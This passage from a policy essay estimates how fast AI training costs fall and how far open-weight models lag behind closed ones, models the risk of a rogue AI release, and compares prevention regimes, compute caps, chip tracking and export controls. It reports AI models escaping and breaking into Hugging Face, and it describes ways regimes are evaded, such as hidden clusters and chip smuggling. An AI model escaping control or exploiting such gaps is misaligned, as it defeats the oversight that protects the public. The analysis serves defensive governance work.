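Past prices offer a rougher check. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* compares the $43,000 to $50,000 that OpenAI's GPT-2 XL cost to train in 2019 with a 2024 replication for $672, a fall of about 2.3-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. They also cite a company that claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its price after two years, or about threefold a year. All three rates include the effect of cheaper chips, so they should exceed sixfold, but all are below it. They involve small or old models, which may be a poor guide to billion-dollar ones. Still, if the cost of a billion-dollar capability fell as fast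 as the image classifier's, it would be $5 million after four years. For planning, a range of three- to sixfold a year seems more defensible than a single number.

These figures cover only the computing for the final training run and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. Outsiders may also not get the full discount. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues conclude that algorithmic advances increasingly stay inside the leading companies.

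To estimate the number of actors from the price, suppose that ten times as many organizations can spend $10 million as can spend $100 million, which is roughly how company sizes are distributed. With sixfold annual gains, 12 actors would become 72 after one year and about 2,600 after three. With threefold gains, they would become 36 and then 324. These are upper limits, because most organizations that could pay would never try, but even at the slower rate the number would outgrow any arrangement that depends on knowing everyone personally.

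### How long open weights take to arrive

Once a company publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. Flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. By December 3, when it was the strongest open-weight model, it was 93 days behind, since the gap grows until the next release. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

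Epoch AI's own index gives a similar result, an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind closed ones in hacking, the skill most relevant to an AI that escapes. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, but warned that this does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American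 models, though it was probably the best open-weight model when it was released.

Headline estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to the public tests. Companies with closed models may also have had stronger models in private before any appeared on an index, as Raschka notes.

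Even the longest of these estimates is under a year, whereas the cost of a billion-dollar capability takes nearly four years to fall to $1 million at sixfold annual gains. As long as companies keep publishing strong models, the number of actors a defense must cover will depend mainly on publication and much less on the price of training. If they stopped, the price would again determine how quickly that number grows.

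### Turning a count into a risk

Suppose each of N actors has a probability p of releasing a rogue AI in a given year. One actor gets through the year without a release with probability 1 − p. All of them do so with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each actor's chance of failure, p, is 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 percent for 10 actors, 10 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000. Nobody has measured p, and 0.1 percent is only an illustration. Keeping the overall risk at 1 percent with 1,000 actors would require each to lower its p to about 0.001 percent, 100 times less.

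Years count in the same way as actors. If p stays the same, ten actors over a century run the same 63 percent risk as 1,000 actors in one year. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reaches a similar view by a different argument, guessing that the world could survive a handful of governments with superintelligent AIs, but not indefinitely. It notes that nuclear deterrence has so far had only nine participants.

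Real actors also differ in how careful they are. If 990 of the 1,000 have a p of 0.01 percent and ten reckless ones have a p of 5 percent, the total risk is about 46 percent. Dealing with just those ten would cut it to about 9 percent. Focusing on the reckless actors can therefore be more useful than watching everybody, provided someone can identify them.

The formula multiplies the probabilities together, which is correct only if the failures are independent, and they may well not be. A thousand companies might run copies of the same open-weight model with the same hidden flaw, or the same commercial race might make them all careless at once. If they all fail together or not at all, the chance of at least one release in a year drops from 63 percent to 0.1 percent. But the expected number of releases is still one per year. Independent failures spread the releases out, while fully correlated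 failures produce none in 999 years out of 1,000 and a thousand at once in the remaining year. A society that can handle one rogue AI at a time would much prefer independent failures. A failure can also make later ones less likely, if other actors hear about it and fix the same fault.

The argument so far counts any single release as a disaster, which is right only if success means preventing every release. If society can contain some releases, the relevant risk is that one gets past every defense. Suppose responders contain 99 of every 100. Then 1,000 actors with a p of 0.1 percent produce an uncontained release with a probability of about 1 percent a year, the same as ten actors with no containment. A hundredfold improvement in containment therefore offsets a hundredfold increase in actors. This is the best quantitative argument for distributed defense, but it fails if responders can't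 contain a sufficiently capable system whatever their resources, or if many releases arrive together and overwhelm them.

### The leaders' head start

Falling costs help leaders as well as latecomers. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which a given capability gets cheaper and more actors can reach it, from a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more capability. At sixfold annual gains, $1 billion spent on training next year buys what would have cost $6 billion this year. By the time followers can afford to match today's best models, the leaders have better ones. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up."

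Leading developers are also spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That spending covers running models as well as training them, but few followers can match its growth.

Leading developers will therefore usually reach a dangerous capability first, which gives society what Pilz and colleagues call a "critical period" before others have it. In that time, somebody has to notice the danger, build a defense and get it to the people who need it. With current lags, the period lasts roughly three to seven months. It begins when the leader's model gains the ability, which may be well before anyone finds it, because developers that don't test rigorously can miss what their own models can do.

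This is sometimes feasible for software. A browser maker can fix a hole in days and send the update to most users soon after. But the fix can help attackers. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks by studying security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. In October 2026, a wave of critical vulnerabilities put defenders under heavy pressure. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took reports of overstretched responders as a sign that the system was working, but expected the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Equipment that hospitals or factories rarely update would need a much longer head start.

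A few months is too short for biology. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization, and no earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast. Pilz and colleagues add that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for something a weaker model helped design.

The head start can also shrink. Some abilities have a ceiling beyond which more computing adds almost nothing. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. Followers catch up once the leader reaches such a ceiling, although a leader with more chips can still run more copies for defense. Theft or early release of the weights ends the head start immediately.

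Rogue AI poses a harder problem than misuse because the dangerous property may be that nobody can control the model. The leader then can't safely use it for defense. The leader can refuse to deploy it, but as efficiency improves, someone less cautious can eventually build an equivalent. Pilz and colleagues think that a long pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and that even these might not achieve full control. This is close to the case for central control, though they see such measures as a response to particular capabilities, not as a permanent arrangement.

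A head start doesn't protect anyone from the leader either. The company that reaches a new capability first is also the first that can lose control of it, when people understand the system least. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, one of the leaders, so a count of only the followers would have missed them.

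## Ranking prevention regimes by how much they intrude

A prevention regime is a set of rules, monitoring and penalties meant to keep anyone from building or spreading dangerous AI. As more actors become able to do this, a regime that aims to stop all of them has to reach more people. The seven kinds of regime below, ordered from least to most intrusive, cover most of what governments and researchers have proposed.

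| Regime | Who is watched | What the watcher sees | Who enforces | Which rogue AI still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary commitments and outside audits | Companies that agree to it | What the company shows its auditor | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Any system from a company that did not sign |
| 2. Licensing and testing | Frontier developers in one country | Test results before release | A national regulator | A model that escapes before release, or a foreign one |
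| 3. Government evaluators inside companies | The same developers | Unreleased models and their internal use | A national regulator | A model whose danger the tests miss, or a foreign one |
| 4. Registration and inspection of large data centers | Owners of very many chips | Where the chips are and how much computing they do | National agencies, perhaps with foreign inspectors | A copy on a small cluster, or a system that a registered owner trains legally |
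| 5. Caps on training worldwide | Anyone who trains large models | The size of each training run | States, through an international body | An existing model, or an efficient new one under the cap |
| 6. Limits on small clusters and on publishing algorithms | Owners of a few dozen chips, and AI researchers | What each cluster is doing and what researchers publish | The same states, with their police | A system built on hidden hardware |
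| 7. Monitoring of individuals | Researchers first, then possibly anyone with a computer | Jobs, contacts and computer use | Police and intelligence agencies | A program that copies itself while nobody is at a keyboard |

The ranking mainly reflects how many people each regime affects. A government evaluator inside a company sees far more than a data center inspector, but few people work at such companies. Governments can also adopt one regime without those ranked below it, for example by inspecting data centers without licensing anybody.

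### Promises, audits and the first laws

The most prominent promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until the companies agreed to a schedule in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing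 their work. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, is also voluntary. Its signers accept that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Stanciuc reports that the AI companies that signed promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

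Only six of the twelve developers counted earlier as able to train a leading model have signed the accord or the Paris Call, and none of the six is Chinese. Five signed the accord, counting SpaceX as the owner of the company that makes Grok. Three signed the Paris Call, and two of those had already signed the accord. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, lists the Paris Call's signers as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society groups.

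In a September letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. They asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

A few binding rules already exist. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Both go further than a voluntary promise, but neither requires developers to get a license before training a model. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) finds that the European law is weakly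 enforced against American companies, exempts military AI, and does not prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence.

### Licenses and government evaluators

Three serious bills on frontier AI are pending in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

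The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which had Republican sponsors and was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version drops that aim, and no Republican has formally joined it.

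Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Like FRONTIER, the act relies on independent organizations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, belongs on the third rung. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, including for internal use. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The government could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The bill has one Republican backer. Its emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost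 immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these bills. OpenAI was still testing the models when they escaped, so a rule that applies only before release would have come too late. Evaluators inside the company could have seen the models earlier. But models could also escape during an evaluator's own test, unless the evaluator has a more secure place to run it.

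Congress has not moved quickly on weaker bills either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The same month, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley.

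All three frontier bills would also apply only within the United States. An American evaluator would never see a model that a Chinese company trains and publishes, although anyone in the United States can download it. That is the usual argument for moving up to rules about computing, which other countries could share.

### A high cap on computing

Aguirre combines measures from several levels of this ranking. He wants to prevent superintelligence and to allow AGI only if its developers can show that they control it. He proposes that governments require developers to report any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Governments would also ban training a model with more than 10^27 operations or running one at more than 10^20 operations per second. As of March 2025, no model had reached the training cap.

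The count includes the computing used to produce a model's training data. To close the loophole of distillation, a company that trains a small model on a large model's answers must also count the computing used to train the large model.

Aguirre thinks that a cap on computing alone would not prevent a dangerous AGI unless it were very low, so he adds liability. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would be responsible for any harm, even if they were not at fault, and grossly negligent executives could face criminal charges. A developer could escape this strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or by using well under a tenth of the computing the cap allows. Licensing rules would be stricter for systems that combine more of the three dangerous properties (autonomy, generality and capability).

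He writes that none of this needs "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance," because a handful of companies make the relevant chips and could enforce the limits through the hardware. Only clusters of roughly 1,000 or more H100s, Nvidia data center chips often used as a unit of computing power, would need regular permission to keep computing. He still expects privacy objections, and concedes that at the national level the arrangement looks a lot like nationalizing computation.

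Aguirre's plan would leave most people alone, but a rogue AI could exist under it. The cap is high enough to permit very capable systems, and a stolen or published model could run on a cluster too small to need permission.

### The strictest detailed proposal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence, published a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with 15 articles. It covers the fifth and sixth rungs and part of the seventh. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

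| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^27 operations | 10^24 operations |
| Further training of existing models banned above | Counts toward the same cap | 10^23 operations |
| Reporting or approval needed above | 10^25 operations | 10^22 operations |
| Clusters under supervision | About 1,000 H100s or more | More than 16 H100s |
| Limits on AI research | None on publishing algorithms | Bans on work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train |

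The draft's training cap is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, and some existing models already exceed it. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could lawfully train it again from scratch. People could still use existing models, but a lower cap on further training is meant to keep anyone from improving them much.

A developer who wanted to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of how much computing the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the treaty body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

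The cluster limit helps enforce the training limits, especially the ban. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 works at half its top speed in a low-precision number format, or about 10^15 operations per second. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen would do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that speed, it would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in a little over seven days and the ban at 10^24 in about two years.

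Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Any set of more than sixteen, in one room or networked, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters and would update the list every 90 days.

Finding the sites is the hard part. According to Scher and colleagues, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. For sites with 1,000 it is unclear, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The treaty's limit of 16 chips is well below 100.

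The research limits are more controversial. They would forbid research on significantly better training methods for general AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. The ban would also cover funding, teaching or publishing work that the treaty body classified as prohibited. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications would remain unrestricted.

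To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 people do technical work at the top AI companies and that probably only hundreds of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge. Watching 5,000 people intrudes far less than Bostrom's Panopticon, but it already means monitoring individuals. It would also miss forbidden research by existing AI models, which Scher and colleagues recognize is much harder to detect than the training of a new model.

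An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the system, and each country could veto decisions. The head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately if delay were dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Violators would face sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

### Why a regime climbs

Scher and colleagues would restrict research because algorithms keep improving. They assume that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Inspectors would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters at the same rate to keep catching the same dangerous systems. A limit of 16 H100s would become about five after one year, two after the next and less than one after three years. If the computing needed fell sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the limit would fall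 below one chip within two years.

Aguirre's limit of 1,000 chips starts higher, so it would take longer to fall to a single H100. That would take a little over six years at the threefold rate and about four at the sixfold rate. He admits that caps may have to tighten and that a system aimed at large clusters would eventually "catch" individual chips.

In this way a regime can climb from the fifth rung to the seventh even if no one wanted to monitor private citizens. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and consider it morally undesirable. They would rather stop algorithms from improving now, by monitoring a few thousand researchers, than have to monitor everyone's computers later.

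Their plan therefore depends mainly on whether the research ban would hold. A large secret project would probably attract attention, but they concede that work on a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computing needed about 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate.

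Delay has already weakened the draft. Scher and colleagues set its cap slightly below the compute used to train leading models in 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. More than a year of threefold algorithmic progress has probably used up that margin, so a legal training run of 10^24 operations could now produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.

The draft also assumes that existing models are not dangerous to run, which was plausible in August 2025. Scher and colleagues warn that if someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments will need to control inference too, by more invasive means. The July 2026 break-in showed that running an existing model can be enough to cause a serious incident. A treaty signed today might have to start with more intrusive controls than the draft contains.

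Governments can also move to more intrusive regimes deliberately, as they come to trust one another or take the danger more seriously. Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path that begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs come next, followed by tests of verification methods and finally the full treaty. The White House accord may be a first step of this kind at home. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to make it binding.

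### Could better defenses stop the climb?

Falling costs force a regime upward only if the level of capability that counts as dangerous stays fixed. Ho and colleagues' equation, C = k log F + b, shows why. Let C* be the capability at which a rogue AI would overwhelm society's defenses. The computing needed to build such a system, F*, is then given by

log F* = (C* − b) / k

Better algorithms raise b, which lowers F*, so the regime has to cover smaller clusters. A research ban would keep b from rising. Better defenses would raise C*, because a system would need to be more capable to do irreparable harm. If defenses raised C* as fast as algorithms raise b, F* would stay constant and the regime would not need to become more intrusive.

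Defenses would still help if they improved only half as fast as algorithms. F* would then fall about 2.4-fold a year instead of sixfold, and the 16-chip limit would drop to a single chip in about three years instead of one and a half. This calculation shows what defenses would have to achieve. It isn't evidence that they will, because nobody has measured C* or how fast it is changing.

Scher and colleagues answer that it is "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against, and they give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defense eventually wins, as it may in software, attackers could have time to strike before defenders have fixed everything.

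This reply is strong because C* depends on the weakest defense. Excellent software security would not raise it if an engineered pathogen remained easy to make and hard to stop. But Scher and colleagues support the claim with examples and do not estimate how large the gap in defense is or how long it would last. A weak defense in one area is also a reason to work on that area first. If biology is the problem, controls on who can order the necessary materials might raise C* while intruding much less on privacy than inspecting every computer.

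Anyone who insists that no rogue AI may ever exist must accept more intrusive prevention regimes, because stronger defenses do not meet that standard. If a rogue AI that society can contain is acceptable, how intrusive a regime must be depends on how quickly the weakest defenses improve.

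## Controlling computing power instead of people

Controlling computing power is the usual proposal for a middle course between voluntary promises, which bind only the companies that make them, and monitoring individuals, which would intrude on nearly everyone's life. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, so an authority that tracked where those chips were and how they were used could leave almost everyone else alone.

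Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to AI development, and find compute easier to govern in four respects. It is detectable, since a data center of the type that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 probably draws more than 100 megawatts, and only about 140 that large existed in 2023. It is excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each type runs. Finally, its production depends on very few firms. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC uses them to manufacture most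 leading AI chips, and Nvidia has had over 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on.

The authority would watch these firms, the dealers who resell their chips, the owners of large data centers, cloud companies, and the cloud companies' biggest customers. It would have no reason to watch people with laptops, phones or gaming computers, or a student who rents a few chips for a week. In early 2024, renting enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million, which is too much for any individual, university laboratory or start-up, according to Sastry and colleagues.

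Watching only the famous AI companies would probably leave out most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

### Following the chips

A full system of compute control would give each chip a unique identifier at the factory and require makers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer to an international registry. Auditors could then notice when a shipment disappeared. They could also check for unregistered "ghost chips" by comparing a factory's declared output with the materials it bought. Sastry and colleagues say that nobody has yet settled how to add an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip.

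The registry records where a chip should be, so someone has to check that it is there. Inspectors can visit, or a trusted server can send a coded message that the chip answers using a secret key stored inside it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the answer comes back ten milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server, whatever route the signal took. The timing check works only while the key stays secret, and it doesn't reveal who is using the chip remotely.

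Controlling computing power would require cloud companies to identify their large customers, much as banks do. The companies already meter usage for billing, and can tell from the totals that some customers use too little to train a frontier model. If a dangerous system turned up on rented machines, a regulator could have the cloud company shut it down and find out who had launched it. The ability to do this may be the most useful part of these controls if a rogue AI copies itself to outside servers.

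Developers would also have to declare any training run above a set size, and inspectors would check the declarations. One crude but inexpensive check is network traffic, because a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a cluster in training mostly reads files stored on site. Electricity use is another clue, but only in buildings used solely for AI, because other power-hungry work would hide the signal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes separate data centers for AI and estimates that countries could arrange this within one to two years. It also advises keeping them away from military bases, where inspectors might see secrets unrelated to AI.

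A country that wanted to cheat would not declare its data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find undeclared data centers, including satellite and infrared images, records from suppliers of specialized equipment, and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors could also check a building's plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Checking a training run

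None of this shows an inspector what a declared cluster has been used to train. A medical model and a tool for hacking hospital computers need the same hardware and may differ only in code and data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme to tell them apart without giving a company's secrets to a government.

In Shavit's scheme, every data center chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in its memory. The company training the model keeps a transcript of the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors pick chips at random and read the saved copies. The company has to match each copy to a transcript, and both sides then use a secure procedure to check that the training described in the transcript would have produced those weights. They compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that reveal almost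 nothing about its contents. A saved copy that matches no transcript is evidence of a hidden training run.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose a company used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, and each of those chips saved at least one copy. A random sample of 300 chips would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. A sample of 300 would also be enough for a company ten times larger, because the required sample depends on the share of chips used for the run. If that share were 0.1 percent, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips, but the run would be slow. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 0.1 percent is 100 chips, which at 10^15 operations per second each would take more than three years to perform 10^25 operations.

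The transcript would let governments write more specific rules than a limit on the size of a training run. Inspectors could see whether the training data included code for attacking computers, how much of the training used reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), and how well the finished model did on agreed tests. The scheme has to withstand cheating by government hackers. Shavit presents it as a list of engineering problems still to be solved.

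The 2025 proposals add alternatives in case the chips prove untrustworthy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines on-site cameras, whistleblower programs and chip custody records with technical checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* goes further than Shavit, since the chips themselves would check compliance with the rules. In 2026 the leading companies began to discuss measuring the model instead of the hardware. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. An inspector can count chips from outside but would need access to the model to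 confirm its loss.

### Export controls in practice

Governments have built little of this, but the United States has tried the bluntest part, restricting who can get the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been expanding controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022, mainly to hold back China. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licenses worldwide and covered some model weights as well as chips. In May 2025 the next administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally repealed most of the rule, including the category for weights.

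The controls had a large gap because a Chinese company that could not import the best Nvidia chips could rent them in another country. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through third countries. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licenses, except for American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

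"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 10^15 operations per second each, that many chips would take about five months to finish a run of 10^25 operations and four years to finish one of 10^26. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings, because linked data centers count as one under the rule.

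Companies have evaded the controls from the beginning. By early 2024, Sastry and colleagues had listed smuggling, using chips just below the limits and renting cloud computing as ways around them. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with restricted chips, using more such chips in Thailand, and distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

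*Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew attention because it came close to the leading American systems with comparatively little computing power. Either Kratsios is right and Moonshot got around the controls, or he is wrong and Moonshot needed less computing power than the people who designed the controls assumed. In both cases, the controls did not prevent the release of a nearly leading open-weight model.

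They may still slow the next one. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The forecast comes from a company with an interest in the rule, which is only weeks old. If it is right, the lag of the strongest open-weight models, now a few months, could grow by half a year or more just before each new release.

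The same article reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has fallen behind schedule on GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, so chip controls don't explain the whole delay. It also reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, matches models three or four times its size. A chip shortage gives developers a reason to find such designs. If it lasts, it also gives China a reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government can control, which Sastry and colleagues call decoupling.

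These controls are a narrower defense against rogue AI than their scale suggests. They restrict one country's companies but leave American companies free to train whatever they like. One of those American companies is OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face.

### Where to draw the line

Most compute rules set a threshold, a number of training operations above which a developer has duties or needs permission. A threshold works only if dangerous models lie above it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of training compute had usually been too high. The next day, backslashN (2026) passed on a clarification in *backslashN's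 Shortform* that the count includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

A lower threshold requires inspectors to find smaller clusters. The table uses the same H100 speed of 10^15 operations per second and a 100-day run. The last column follows Scher and colleagues' view of how easy sites of each size are to find.

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Who draws a line there | Could inspectors find the site? |
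|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | About 116,000 | Aguirre's proposed ban | Easily |
| 10^26 | About 11,600 | California's 2025 law | Probably |
| 10^25 | About 1,160 | The EU's AI Act | Unclear |
| 10^24 | About 116 | Scher and colleagues' proposed ban | Perhaps only with difficulty |

Neither Aguirre's ban nor a rule that starts at 10^26 operations would have covered the Claude models trained with less than 10^26, which were all at least ten times below the ban's limit. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic treated 10^26 as a starting point when it supported the California law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic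 more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and favor the rich laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said this was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, makes that difference look much smaller. The worry about cost is reasonable, and limiting the rule to large developers would address most of it. But small developers can lose control of a model too, so a defense that exempts them leaves a gap where the number of actors is growing.

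Lower thresholds also catch more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A regulator could keep the number steady by raising the threshold as the frontier advances, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest training run so far. A moving threshold suits a regulator concerned with new abilities, but it is much less suitable for a permanent ban on a dangerous ability, because the ability does not become safer when newer models overtake it.

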